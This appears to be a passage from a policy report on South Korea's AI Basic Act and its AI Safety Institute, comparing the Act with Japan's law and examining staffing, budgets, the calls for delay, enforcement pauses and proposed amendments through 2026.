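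South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the study that have put binding legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. They are also the only ones to make a duty depend on a property of the model, its training compute. Elsewhere, duties depend on what a company does or how people use the system. Schwab and colleagues call South Korea the "regional outlier" in Asia, where Japan, Singapore and India rely on voluntary guidance and on tests that the government runs or publishes.

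South Korea's coverage is more limited than this suggests. The study lists sixteen Korean provisions in five documents, of which only the Act and its enforcement decree are binding. Five of the eight binding provisions concern risk assessment. None mentions a catastrophic danger such as biological weapons or loss of control, although the Act does cover risks to public health and critical infrastructure. South Korea has "nominal" coverage of all four subjects, but only one provision on reporting serious incidents.

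Neither the South Korean Act nor its decree gives operators a channel for reporting safety incidents to the government. The only reporting rule the researchers found is in the financial regulator's voluntary guidelines of January 2026. Under these, banks and other financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that could spread through the financial system, including one that has not yet happened. The guidelines set no fixed deadline and no penalty. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for operators above the compute threshold, which could fill part of this gap.

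The study is inconsistent on one point about Korea. Its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation duty. The summary is probably closer to the truth, because Article 30 deals with certification, which the Act mostly encourages, and Article 32 requires operators to assess risks without requiring any particular test of the model.

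Some caution is also due because nobody on the team read Korean well. They used one AI model to translate the Korean texts and another to check the translation, and had experts settle the differences. They also based their four subjects partly on the EU's AI Act, so a law that borrowed from the EU, as South Korea's did, will tend to do well. Neither problem is likely to overturn the main result, since a duty that begins at a compute threshold is easy to recognise in any language.

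### Which countries bind frontier developers

Hosting an AI summit is a poor predictor of whether a country has frontier duties. Of the four hosts, only South Korea has written its own, while France has one because it belongs to the EU. At the end of Britain's summit, Rishi Sunak told reporters that binding requirements would probably be needed, according to Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*. By July 2026 Britain had twelve binding provisions in the study, but all were in laws on online safety and crime, and none applied to developers of general-purpose models. India's only binding document was a set of rules for online intermediaries.

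The location of the leading developers does not explain the duties either. The United States has those companies but no federal duty. California requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Its governor signed that law in September 2025, nine months after the Korean vote, so Korean legislators could not have copied it. The EU and South Korea impose such duties, although neither has a developer with a model above that threshold.

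Wanting to build up the domestic AI industry can also lead a government away from regulation. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law in Canada, because the government's priority was commercialisation. The Korean science ministry had the same priority and still pressed for a law. This difference counts against a simple version of the ambition explanation, in which wanting a strong AI industry leads a government to regulate frontier models.

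Canada had been trying for both an institute and a law. When the government opened the institute in November 2024, it still described its AI bill as part of the same strategy. The bill lapsed two months later, while the Korean one passed. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose demanding duties on AI developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. The Brazilian bill had been pending for more than three years. In Chile, business, academics and civil society all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and a new government then showed no interest in it.

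Legislatures fairly often draft strict AI bills but rarely pass them. In late 2024, South Korea's legislature was near the start of its term, and the two main parties agreed on a text. The failures elsewhere support the view that these domestic conditions mattered, but they do little to explain why the Korean text included a compute threshold.

### South Korea and Japan

Japan is the most useful comparison. Japan and South Korea are both rich American allies with large electronics industries, and they rank third and fourth in the study's overall scores. Neither has a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both joined the network of institutes early, and they passed general AI laws within six months of each other.

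| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI law passed | 28 May 2025 | 26 December 2024 |
| Body that directs AI policy | Headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister | Committee under the president |
| Main duty on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Frontier, high-impact and labelling duties |
| Fines for companies | None | Up to 30 million won |
| Provisions in Schwab and colleagues | 25, none binding | 16, eight binding |

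The Japanese and South Korean institutes have similar origins. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) traces the Japanese institute's background to the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 project on rules for advanced AI that Japan led in 2023. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida explained his decision by saying that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing", according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from Japan's industry ministry (METI), gives almost the same reason. The Japanese government came close to saying that it acted because others were interested, as the emulation explanation predicts.

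The laws are much less alike. Japan's Cabinet Office said the country legislated because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many people were anxious about the technology. Japan's law sets up a national plan and supports research, computing facilities and training. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and may give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate, but the law does not single out models by training compute or require developers to assess their models' risks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) describes the law as relying on information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties. Criminal law and each industry's rules still cover dangerous uses.

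Ambition cannot explain this difference. Japan wanted to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and hoped its law would be a model for the world. South Korea's science minister hoped the same for the Korean law. Both governments wanted a stronger industry and international recognition, but they treated the largest models in opposite ways. Public anxiety cannot explain the difference either, since Japanese officials cited it and still imposed no duty on frontier models.

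Hosting probably does not explain the difference either, although South Korea held an AI safety summit and Japan did not. Japan had led the G7 project, so it also had an international text to uphold, a code of conduct for developers, and it kept that code voluntary. Britain and India also hosted summits without passing a frontier duty, so Japan would probably not have passed one merely because it hosted.

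An explanation based on American pressure would also have to account for why two US allies, South Korea and Japan, responded so differently. If Washington's dislike of strict rules had been decisive, South Korea's approach should have ended up closer to Japan's.

Emulation explains more if we consider which model each country copied. South Korea took its compute threshold from the EU or the United States and wrote it into a statute. Japan's institute began by translating the American standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, then matched its terms to Japan's own guidelines for business, as 유 and colleagues describe. Japan had also led work on an international code, which may have given it less reason to borrow a foreign law. Since both countries borrowed, borrowing alone does not explain why only South Korea made the result binding.

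Timing may have contributed. South Korea's parliament voted while President Biden's order was still in force. By the time Japan's parliament voted five months later, President Trump had revoked the order, and a compute threshold may have seemed less likely to become the international standard. But governments prepare laws for months, so much of Japan's design probably dates from before the revocation.

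The most convincing explanation is how South Korea and Japan usually make rules. The Korean law grew out of bills introduced by legislators. Park argued that in South Korea, a scandal can turn against the government when there is no punitive law. The Japanese law came from the government, which could expect companies to follow its guidance without a punitive law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

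The two countries may therefore differ less in practice than in law. A Japanese guideline of June 2026 requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to fill in check sheets on testing, with a check before release and another after any major update. The guideline is not law, but companies that want government contracts have little choice but to follow it. Korea's frontier duty is law, but in January 2026 the Korean government believed that it applied to no existing model.

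South Korea and Japan differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive. The records of the expert council that advised the Japanese government on AI would help explain why Japan has no compute threshold. If the council's members considered a threshold and dropped it after January 2025, the loss of the American example mattered more than Japan's preference for guidance. If they never considered one, that preference is the more likely reason.

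## What was kept and what was softened after 2024

If South Korea created its safety institutions for a temporary reason, its effort should have faded once that reason no longer applied. By mid-2025, several possible reasons no longer did. President Trump had revoked the American order with the 10²⁶ threshold, France had taken over as summit host, and Lee Jae Myung, whose party had led the impeachment, had replaced President Yoon.

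Survival alone is a weak test, because closing a public body or repealing a law takes more work than keeping it. Suppose an institute created only for a summit has an 80% chance of still being open two years later, and one with deeper support has a 95% chance (both numbers are invented). Finding the institute open then gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, or less than 1 decibel, in favor of deeper support. Staffing, funding and the government's response to calls for delay are better evidence.

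### The institute after two years

The institute existed for fourteen months before the Act gave it a statutory basis in January 2026. It remains part of ETRI, the state research body, and recruits through ETRI's website, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career*. The same page describes its work as in line with the Seoul Declaration. Organisations seldom rewrite their careers pages, so this description is better evidence of how the institute began than of what guides it now.

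| | At the opening, November 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Article 12 of the Act |
| Parent body | ETRI | ETRI |
| People | Eight from ETRI, with about 30 planned | Six technical evaluators |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |

The two staff figures measure different things, so they do not show that the institute shrank. The figure of six covers only the staff who evaluate AI systems. Lee Jeong-heon, a legislator from the governing Democratic Party, published it in September 2026, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (이데일리, 2026) gives comparable figures of 200 for Britain and 34 for the United States, and adds that the Korean institute also has far less money and computing power. Lee raised the shortage again at a parliamentary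 audit in October, arguing that promoting AI and making it safe both mattered, according to *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야* (정, 2026).

In November 2026 the director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea that the evaluators had tested the safety of the models in the national model project. He said they had also taken part in evaluations at Kakao and the National Assembly before those organisations put AI systems to use, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body. An *agent* is a system that carries out tasks by running programs or using outside services, so a mistake can delete files or spend money.

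Testing agents takes more resources than testing chatbots. Evaluators can give a chatbot a fixed list of questions and mark the answers, but they have to watch an agent use tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task. In a cyberattack test, for instance, they check whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target. They must also run each test repeatedly, which uses a lot of computing power. Kim has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, isolated so that a misbehaving agent cannot damage outside systems.

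Access to models is another problem. Kim, the institute's director, said companies don't invite it in just because it wants to evaluate a model, and he hoped to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. He is still looking for ways to see new models before release, so the institute evidently has no general agreements with the main developers, though it may have arrangements for particular tests. It can give companies and the government evidence about a model, but it cannot approve or stop a release.

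He still argues, as he did at the opening, that the institute should help Korean companies abroad. He wants foreign authorities to recognise Korean test results so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each country. This continues the credentials argument, but the institute only hopes to offer this service, and companies cannot yet rely on such recognition.

The institute is also turning towards everyday harm. On 12 November 2026, it and the science ministry started a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous cases for the institute to check. It plans to open a public reporting portal in early 2027. Kim's examples included candidates using AI glasses to cheat in the university entrance exam. None of this requires a frontier model, and the institute's six evaluators will have to divide their time. Kim said the institute could not do every safety evaluation and wanted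 specialist companies to take on some fields.

The British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Korean body kept its name, although if the emulation explanation were right, a copy should have weakened along with its original. This is not strong evidence against emulation, because the name is in Article 12 and changing it would require an amendment.

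### Money for safety and money for chips

Spending shows the government's priorities more clearly. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures from the science ministry's draft 2027 budget, which Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party legislator, obtained from the ministry. Of the ministry's 9.43 trillion won, 6.149 trillion would go to AI models, computing and data. Safety and trust would receive 27.4 billion won, or 0.3% of the total, which covers tests, deepfake countermeasures and ethics work as well as the institute.

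The article's growth rates imply the 2026 amounts. Safety spending would rise 36% to 27.4 billion won, so it was about 20 billion won in 2026 (27.4 / 1.36). Spending on performance and infrastructure would rise 116% to 6.149 trillion won, from about 2.85 trillion (6.149 / 2.16).

| Budget year | Performance and infrastructure | Safety and trust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | 0 | None |
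| 2024 | Not given | Not given | 36 to 1 |
| 2026 | About 2.85 trillion won | About 20 billion won | About 141 to 1 |
| 2027 (draft) | 6.149 trillion won | 27.4 billion won | 224 to 1 |

The ratio in the last row is high largely because of one project, a 3.85 trillion won purchase of servers with AI chips. Without it, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the figure for 2024. The government has increased its spending on safety, but its spending on promoting AI has grown much faster. The planned 36% rise in safety spending for 2027 shows that the government did not lose interest after the summit, but 27.4 billion won is a small sum for a country that describes safe frontier AI as essential.

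The first row complicates the hosting explanation because officials may have planned the first safety spending in the summer of 2023, before Britain named South Korea as a host. Korean governments send each year's budget to the Assembly by early September of the year before. But legislators could also have added the money in the autumn of 2023, and the category is broad enough to include work on deepfakes or ethics unrelated to frontier models. A breakdown of the 2024 figure would show which of these possibilities is correct.

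Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the president's own party, accused the science ministry of promoting AI while neglecting safety. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December 2026, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Lee's criticism shows that some support for AI safety in the Assembly does not depend on opposing the government.

The rules for high-impact AI have a similar staffing problem. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that helps administer them, has eight people on this work, all of whom also have other duties. 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports that under the agency's business plan, this work makes up about 30% of their workload. If that share applies to each person, the eight amount to between two and three full-time posts. The agency's head told legislators he would consider hiring more.

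NIA also hosts the AI Policy Center, which Article 11 of the Act provides for. The center opened on 30 June 2026 (강, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범*), nineteen months after the safety institute. Both are modest units inside existing public bodies, but the president had promised only the safety institute to foreign leaders. The gap is some further evidence that the summit sped up the institute's opening, although the ministry may simply have waited for the Act before opening the center.

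### The calls to delay the Act

Companies asked for more time during the thirteen months between the vote and the Act's entry into force. By April 2025 the head of the internet companies' association wanted a three-year postponement. At least one legislator proposed moving the start to January 2029, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

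The science ministry's delays gave its critics an opening. It published a draft enforcement decree on 8 September 2025, after planning to do so by the end of June, and the formal 40-day notice period began on 12 November. In December, the industry organisation Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98% did not feel ready to comply. Few if any of these companies could have been near the frontier threshold. They had more reason to worry about the labelling and high-impact rules, and about whether those rules applied to them.

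On 24 December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties. It said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and bring it into force with the Act on 22 January (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). But it promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. By then the minister was Bae Kyung-hoon, who in 2024, as LG's head of AI research, had asked the Assembly for minimal standards.

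The requests for delay fit the tolerance version of the champions explanation, but the ministry did not grant them. It could have supported a postponement bill and used the EU's trouble with its own timetable as an excuse. Officials would have had little reason to refuse if they had seen the Act only as a favour to a former president's diplomacy, or only as a help to large companies. They may also have wanted to protect the ministry's new authority, which would fit Park's account of the rivalry between ministries.

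Six days later, on 30 December, the Assembly passed an amendment that merged nine bills. Its main purpose was to give a legal basis to policies the government had already announced, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). It recognised the new name of the presidential committee, provided for a national AI research institute, encouraged public bodies to use AI, and added support for people who have difficulty using it. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that the parts on public purchasing and support for vulnerable groups took effect on 21 July 2026.

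The amendment added measures to promote the industry and removed none of the duties. In the text listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on developing the industry has three new articles, for a total of seventeen. The chapter on ethics and trust still has ten, including Article 32. Articles 40 and 43, on investigations and fines, also remain. Legislators who wanted to weaken the frontier duty did not use the opportunity they had with nine bills under consideration and a deadline three weeks away.

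### Fines, investigations and orders

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with most of its enforcement on hold. According to Asia News Network, the ministry said it would not investigate companies or impose sanctions for at least a year, and might extend that period depending on international standards and market conditions. Officials would instead advise companies through a help desk run by a software industry association.

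The hold is partial. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Eichen, in a guide for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns companies that the ministry can still issue correction orders during the year. The powers remain in the Act, but the ministry is choosing not to use them in ordinary cases and could start doing so no earlier than 22 January 2027.

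Even then, most penalties would be small. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, for failing to appoint a Korean agent where it must have one, or for ignoring an order. A company that breached the frontier duty could be fined only if the ministry found the breach and ordered the company to correct it, and the company refused. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or 0.003% of annual revenue for a foreign company with revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the levels at which it must appoint an agent. The Stimson Center contrasts this with the EU's highest fine of 35 million euros, which is about 2,000 times as much, though the EU reserves that ceiling for banned uses of AI.

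Orders may matter more than fines to a large developer, because a dispute with the ministry is bad publicity and could put public contracts at risk. This is a guess, since the ministry has had almost no occasion to issue orders.

The ministry's guidelines on the frontier duty are much more detailed than its enforcement plans. According to Eichen, a developer should:

- look for risks using research, past incidents and adversarial tests, and update its written assessment every quarter;
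- have a group that is independent of its development, business and marketing teams judge how severe and likely each risk is;
- repeat the assessment after reducing a risk, to check that the measure worked;
- report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, send a first response report within seven days and explain the resolution within fifteen;
- submit its documents within three months of determining that its system is covered.

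Another company can take on these duties by changing the model substantially, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters. This prevents a customer from heavily altering a covered model while leaving the original developer responsible for the result.

The 24-hour rule seems to conflict with the finding by Schwab and colleagues that operators have no binding channel for reporting incidents. This is probably because the guidelines are, according to Eichen, interpretive and not legally binding. A company that ignored the 24-hour limit would be departing from the ministry's reading of the Act, and it is unclear whether a court would agree with the ministry. Still, officials worked out deadlines of one, seven and fifteen days, which suggests they wanted the duty to be more than symbolic.

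### Washington and the 2025 trade talks

Coercion would be easiest to believe as an explanation for the softening of the Act, because the Korean government was negotiating with the Trump administration over tariffs in 2025. The test is whether a Korean concession matched an American demand.

The pause in fines and the high thresholds for appointing a Korean agent are the two obvious candidates for a concession. A foreign company without a Korean office needs an agent if it has total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. These thresholds exempt smaller American companies but still cover the largest ones, whose interests Washington would have been most likely to defend.

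The timing also suggests that the pause was not a response to an American demand. The science minister at the time promised light enforcement in December 2024, before President Trump took office. Korean companies then publicly asked for a grace period, and the ministry included one in its September 2025 plans. On 12 November it set the minimum at one year. The Stimson Center attributes the pause to the companies' requests and the EU's delays.

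Later that week, the American and Korean governments issued a joint fact sheet on their trade agreement. They promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers under rules on digital services, and mentioned network fees and online platform regulation but not the AI Basic Act. The ministry made no major changes to the draft decree when it finalized it about six weeks later, so the public promise produced no visible change in the Act. However, trade talks had been under way since the spring, and American negotiators could have asked for lighter terms before September. The negotiators' records would show whether they did, but neither government has an interest in publishing them.

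The requests South Korea refused are more informative. The ministry kept training compute as the trigger for the frontier duty despite ITIF's objection. It chose a threshold familiar from American rules, however, which may have made the trigger easier to accept. South Korea also kept the agent requirement.

The International Trade Administration's guide does not ask for changes to the Act. It calls the system "flexible but increasingly concrete" and advises American companies to treat compliance as part of entering the market. The agency's job is to help exporters deal with existing foreign rules, so the guide's neutral tone is weak evidence of what trade negotiators were saying. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that by October 2026 Amazon Web Services, the largest American cloud company, was praising Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other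 regulators and calling for rules based on international standards. A company pleased with the first year has no need to ask its government for help, but Amazon Web Services may have been pleased partly because earlier lobbying had worked.

Coercion may still be a minor influence on how gently the ministry enforces the Act. But the Korean companies' requests, which are on the public record, explain that gentleness without an American demand. Such a demand also would not explain why the frontier duty survived.

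### The Act under revision

President Lee's government has kept the frontier duty while making clear that building Korean AI comes first. On 1 October 2026 the presidential committee held a seminar on September's proposal to slow AI development. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the national model developer Upstage, argued that slowing down in South Korea alone would make the gap with foreign companies permanent. He wanted the country to get self-improving AI first and consider a slowdown later. *하정우 부위원장* (서, 2026) reports that the committee's vice chairman, Ha Jung-woo, called safe frontier capability "not a choice but a necessity".

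Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the Act's two categories, high-impact AI and systems above a compute threshold, could not adequately manage frontier models that were becoming more general and harder to predict. His objection applies to any rule that relies on compute, because a developer can improve a model without using much more of it. The decree's other two conditions let officials consider capability and effects, but only for models that have already passed 10²⁶ operations.

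In late March 2026, only two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a 50-person study group to prepare changes, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group started drafting articles in September, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (이, 2026). Where the panels disagree sharply, the drafters may write two versions of an article instead of forcing a compromise. They are also considering AI agents and robots, which the 2024 bills barely addressed. The ministry aimed to propose the changes in the last quarter of the year.

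Legislators have moved faster. Nine amendment bills reached the Assembly between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and 안 describes most of them. Besides Kim Sung-won's proposal for state management of dangerous models, they include:

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Likely effect on companies or public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do | More duties |
| Chae Hyun-il | Security reviews before public bodies use AI | More duties |
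| Jeon Jong-deok | Treat AI that assigns or manages work as high-impact | More duties |
| Lee Hoon-gi | Allow the use of non-personal data for training | Fewer legal doubts |
| Kim Woo-young | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labels | Lighter duties |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Divide labelling duties between developers and service companies | Clearer duties |

The calendar explanation predicted that amendments would soon follow a hurried law, and they did. Ahn's bill is meant to clarify the labelling duties, which Park had found carelessly worded in the Act. But AI also changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026, so some of these bills would have appeared however carefully the Act had been drafted. The bills differ in the direction of their changes, but none of the changes in 안's article would remove the frontier duty, and several would add rules alongside it.

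Another amendment, passed in October 2026, requires government projects to use the public AI Hub to share the AI training data they create, as Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reports. Like the amendment of December 2025, it mainly helps developers. Bills that support the industry have so far become law more easily than bills that add safety duties.

On 6 November the presidential committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and wants a separate law for them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The science minister had mentioned a separate law when legislators objected to the exemption in December 2024, and the government now plans one.

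The older, voluntary approach has continued alongside the Act. On 24 August 2026 the science ministry published national AI ethics principles, with three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven guidelines on matters such as privacy, safety and transparency. Like the ethics standards of 2020, they have no legal force. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, quotes an unnamed industry official who said that companies obviously had to do these things anyway. The ministry plans to add case studies and checklists for particular industries, which could help companies that want to follow the principles but give the ministry no new power to enforce them.

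### "All roar, no bite"

The best-known criticism of the Act is *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, by Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing about the draft decree of September 2025. Min argues that the government neutralised the Act by delaying penalties and narrowing the range of companies it affects. He quotes official documents in which the ministry said the grace period had an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also notes that the ministry could have added high-impact areas by decree but chose not to, and that it set the frontier threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

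Much of this has held up. The ministry has postponed fines, the list remains short, and in January 2026 the government did not believe that any model met the frontier criteria. The human rights commission warned that the vague decree would leave gaps. The Stimson Center gives an example from that month, when xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. At most, the Act would have required a label and imposed a fine for omitting it. Victims would have had to rely on the law against sexual violence, under which a person who makes such images can be imprisoned for five years.

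Other parts of Min's case are weaker. He reads the committee's new name, the National AI *Strategy* Committee, as a turn from oversight to growth, but the committee's first meeting, under President Yoon, was already about investment and industrial use of AI. He describes the grace period as lasting several years, while the ministry has so far committed to one year. He also writes that a company using someone else's AI need not take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. According to Eichen, the company must adopt the developer's measures, adapt them to its own use, and arrange its own human supervision and records. The difference may reflect the later guidelines, which Min could not have seen.

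Min expects the Personal Information Protection Act to be the main check on AI in practice, because the privacy regulator has experience and effective powers. The case of the chatbot Lee Luda supports this view. But privacy law covers how companies use people's data, and a model that helped someone attack a power station might not break any privacy rule. Korean law has no obvious substitute for the frontier duty in dealing with that kind of danger.

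Officials defend the Act as a beginning. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect", the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters two days before it took effect. He said the country had needed a foundation for further discussion. Later events give this claim some support, which it needs because a government can always say the same about a weak law. The duty came into force on schedule despite organised requests to postpone it, and it has survived two amendments, a change of president and the loss of the American rule it resembled.

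South Korea was also early. New York began registering companies in the autumn of 2026 for an AI safety law that starts in 2027, and Australia is preparing to require risk assessments and incident reports, according to ZDNet Korea. If more countries do the same, it will be cheaper for developers to prepare one set of safety documents for all of them, and the Korean duty will cost less to obey and enforce. That would make the duty more useful than one would expect from its small fines, provided the ministry has people who can tell from the documents whether the tests were any good. At present the ministry would have to rely largely on the institute's six evaluators.
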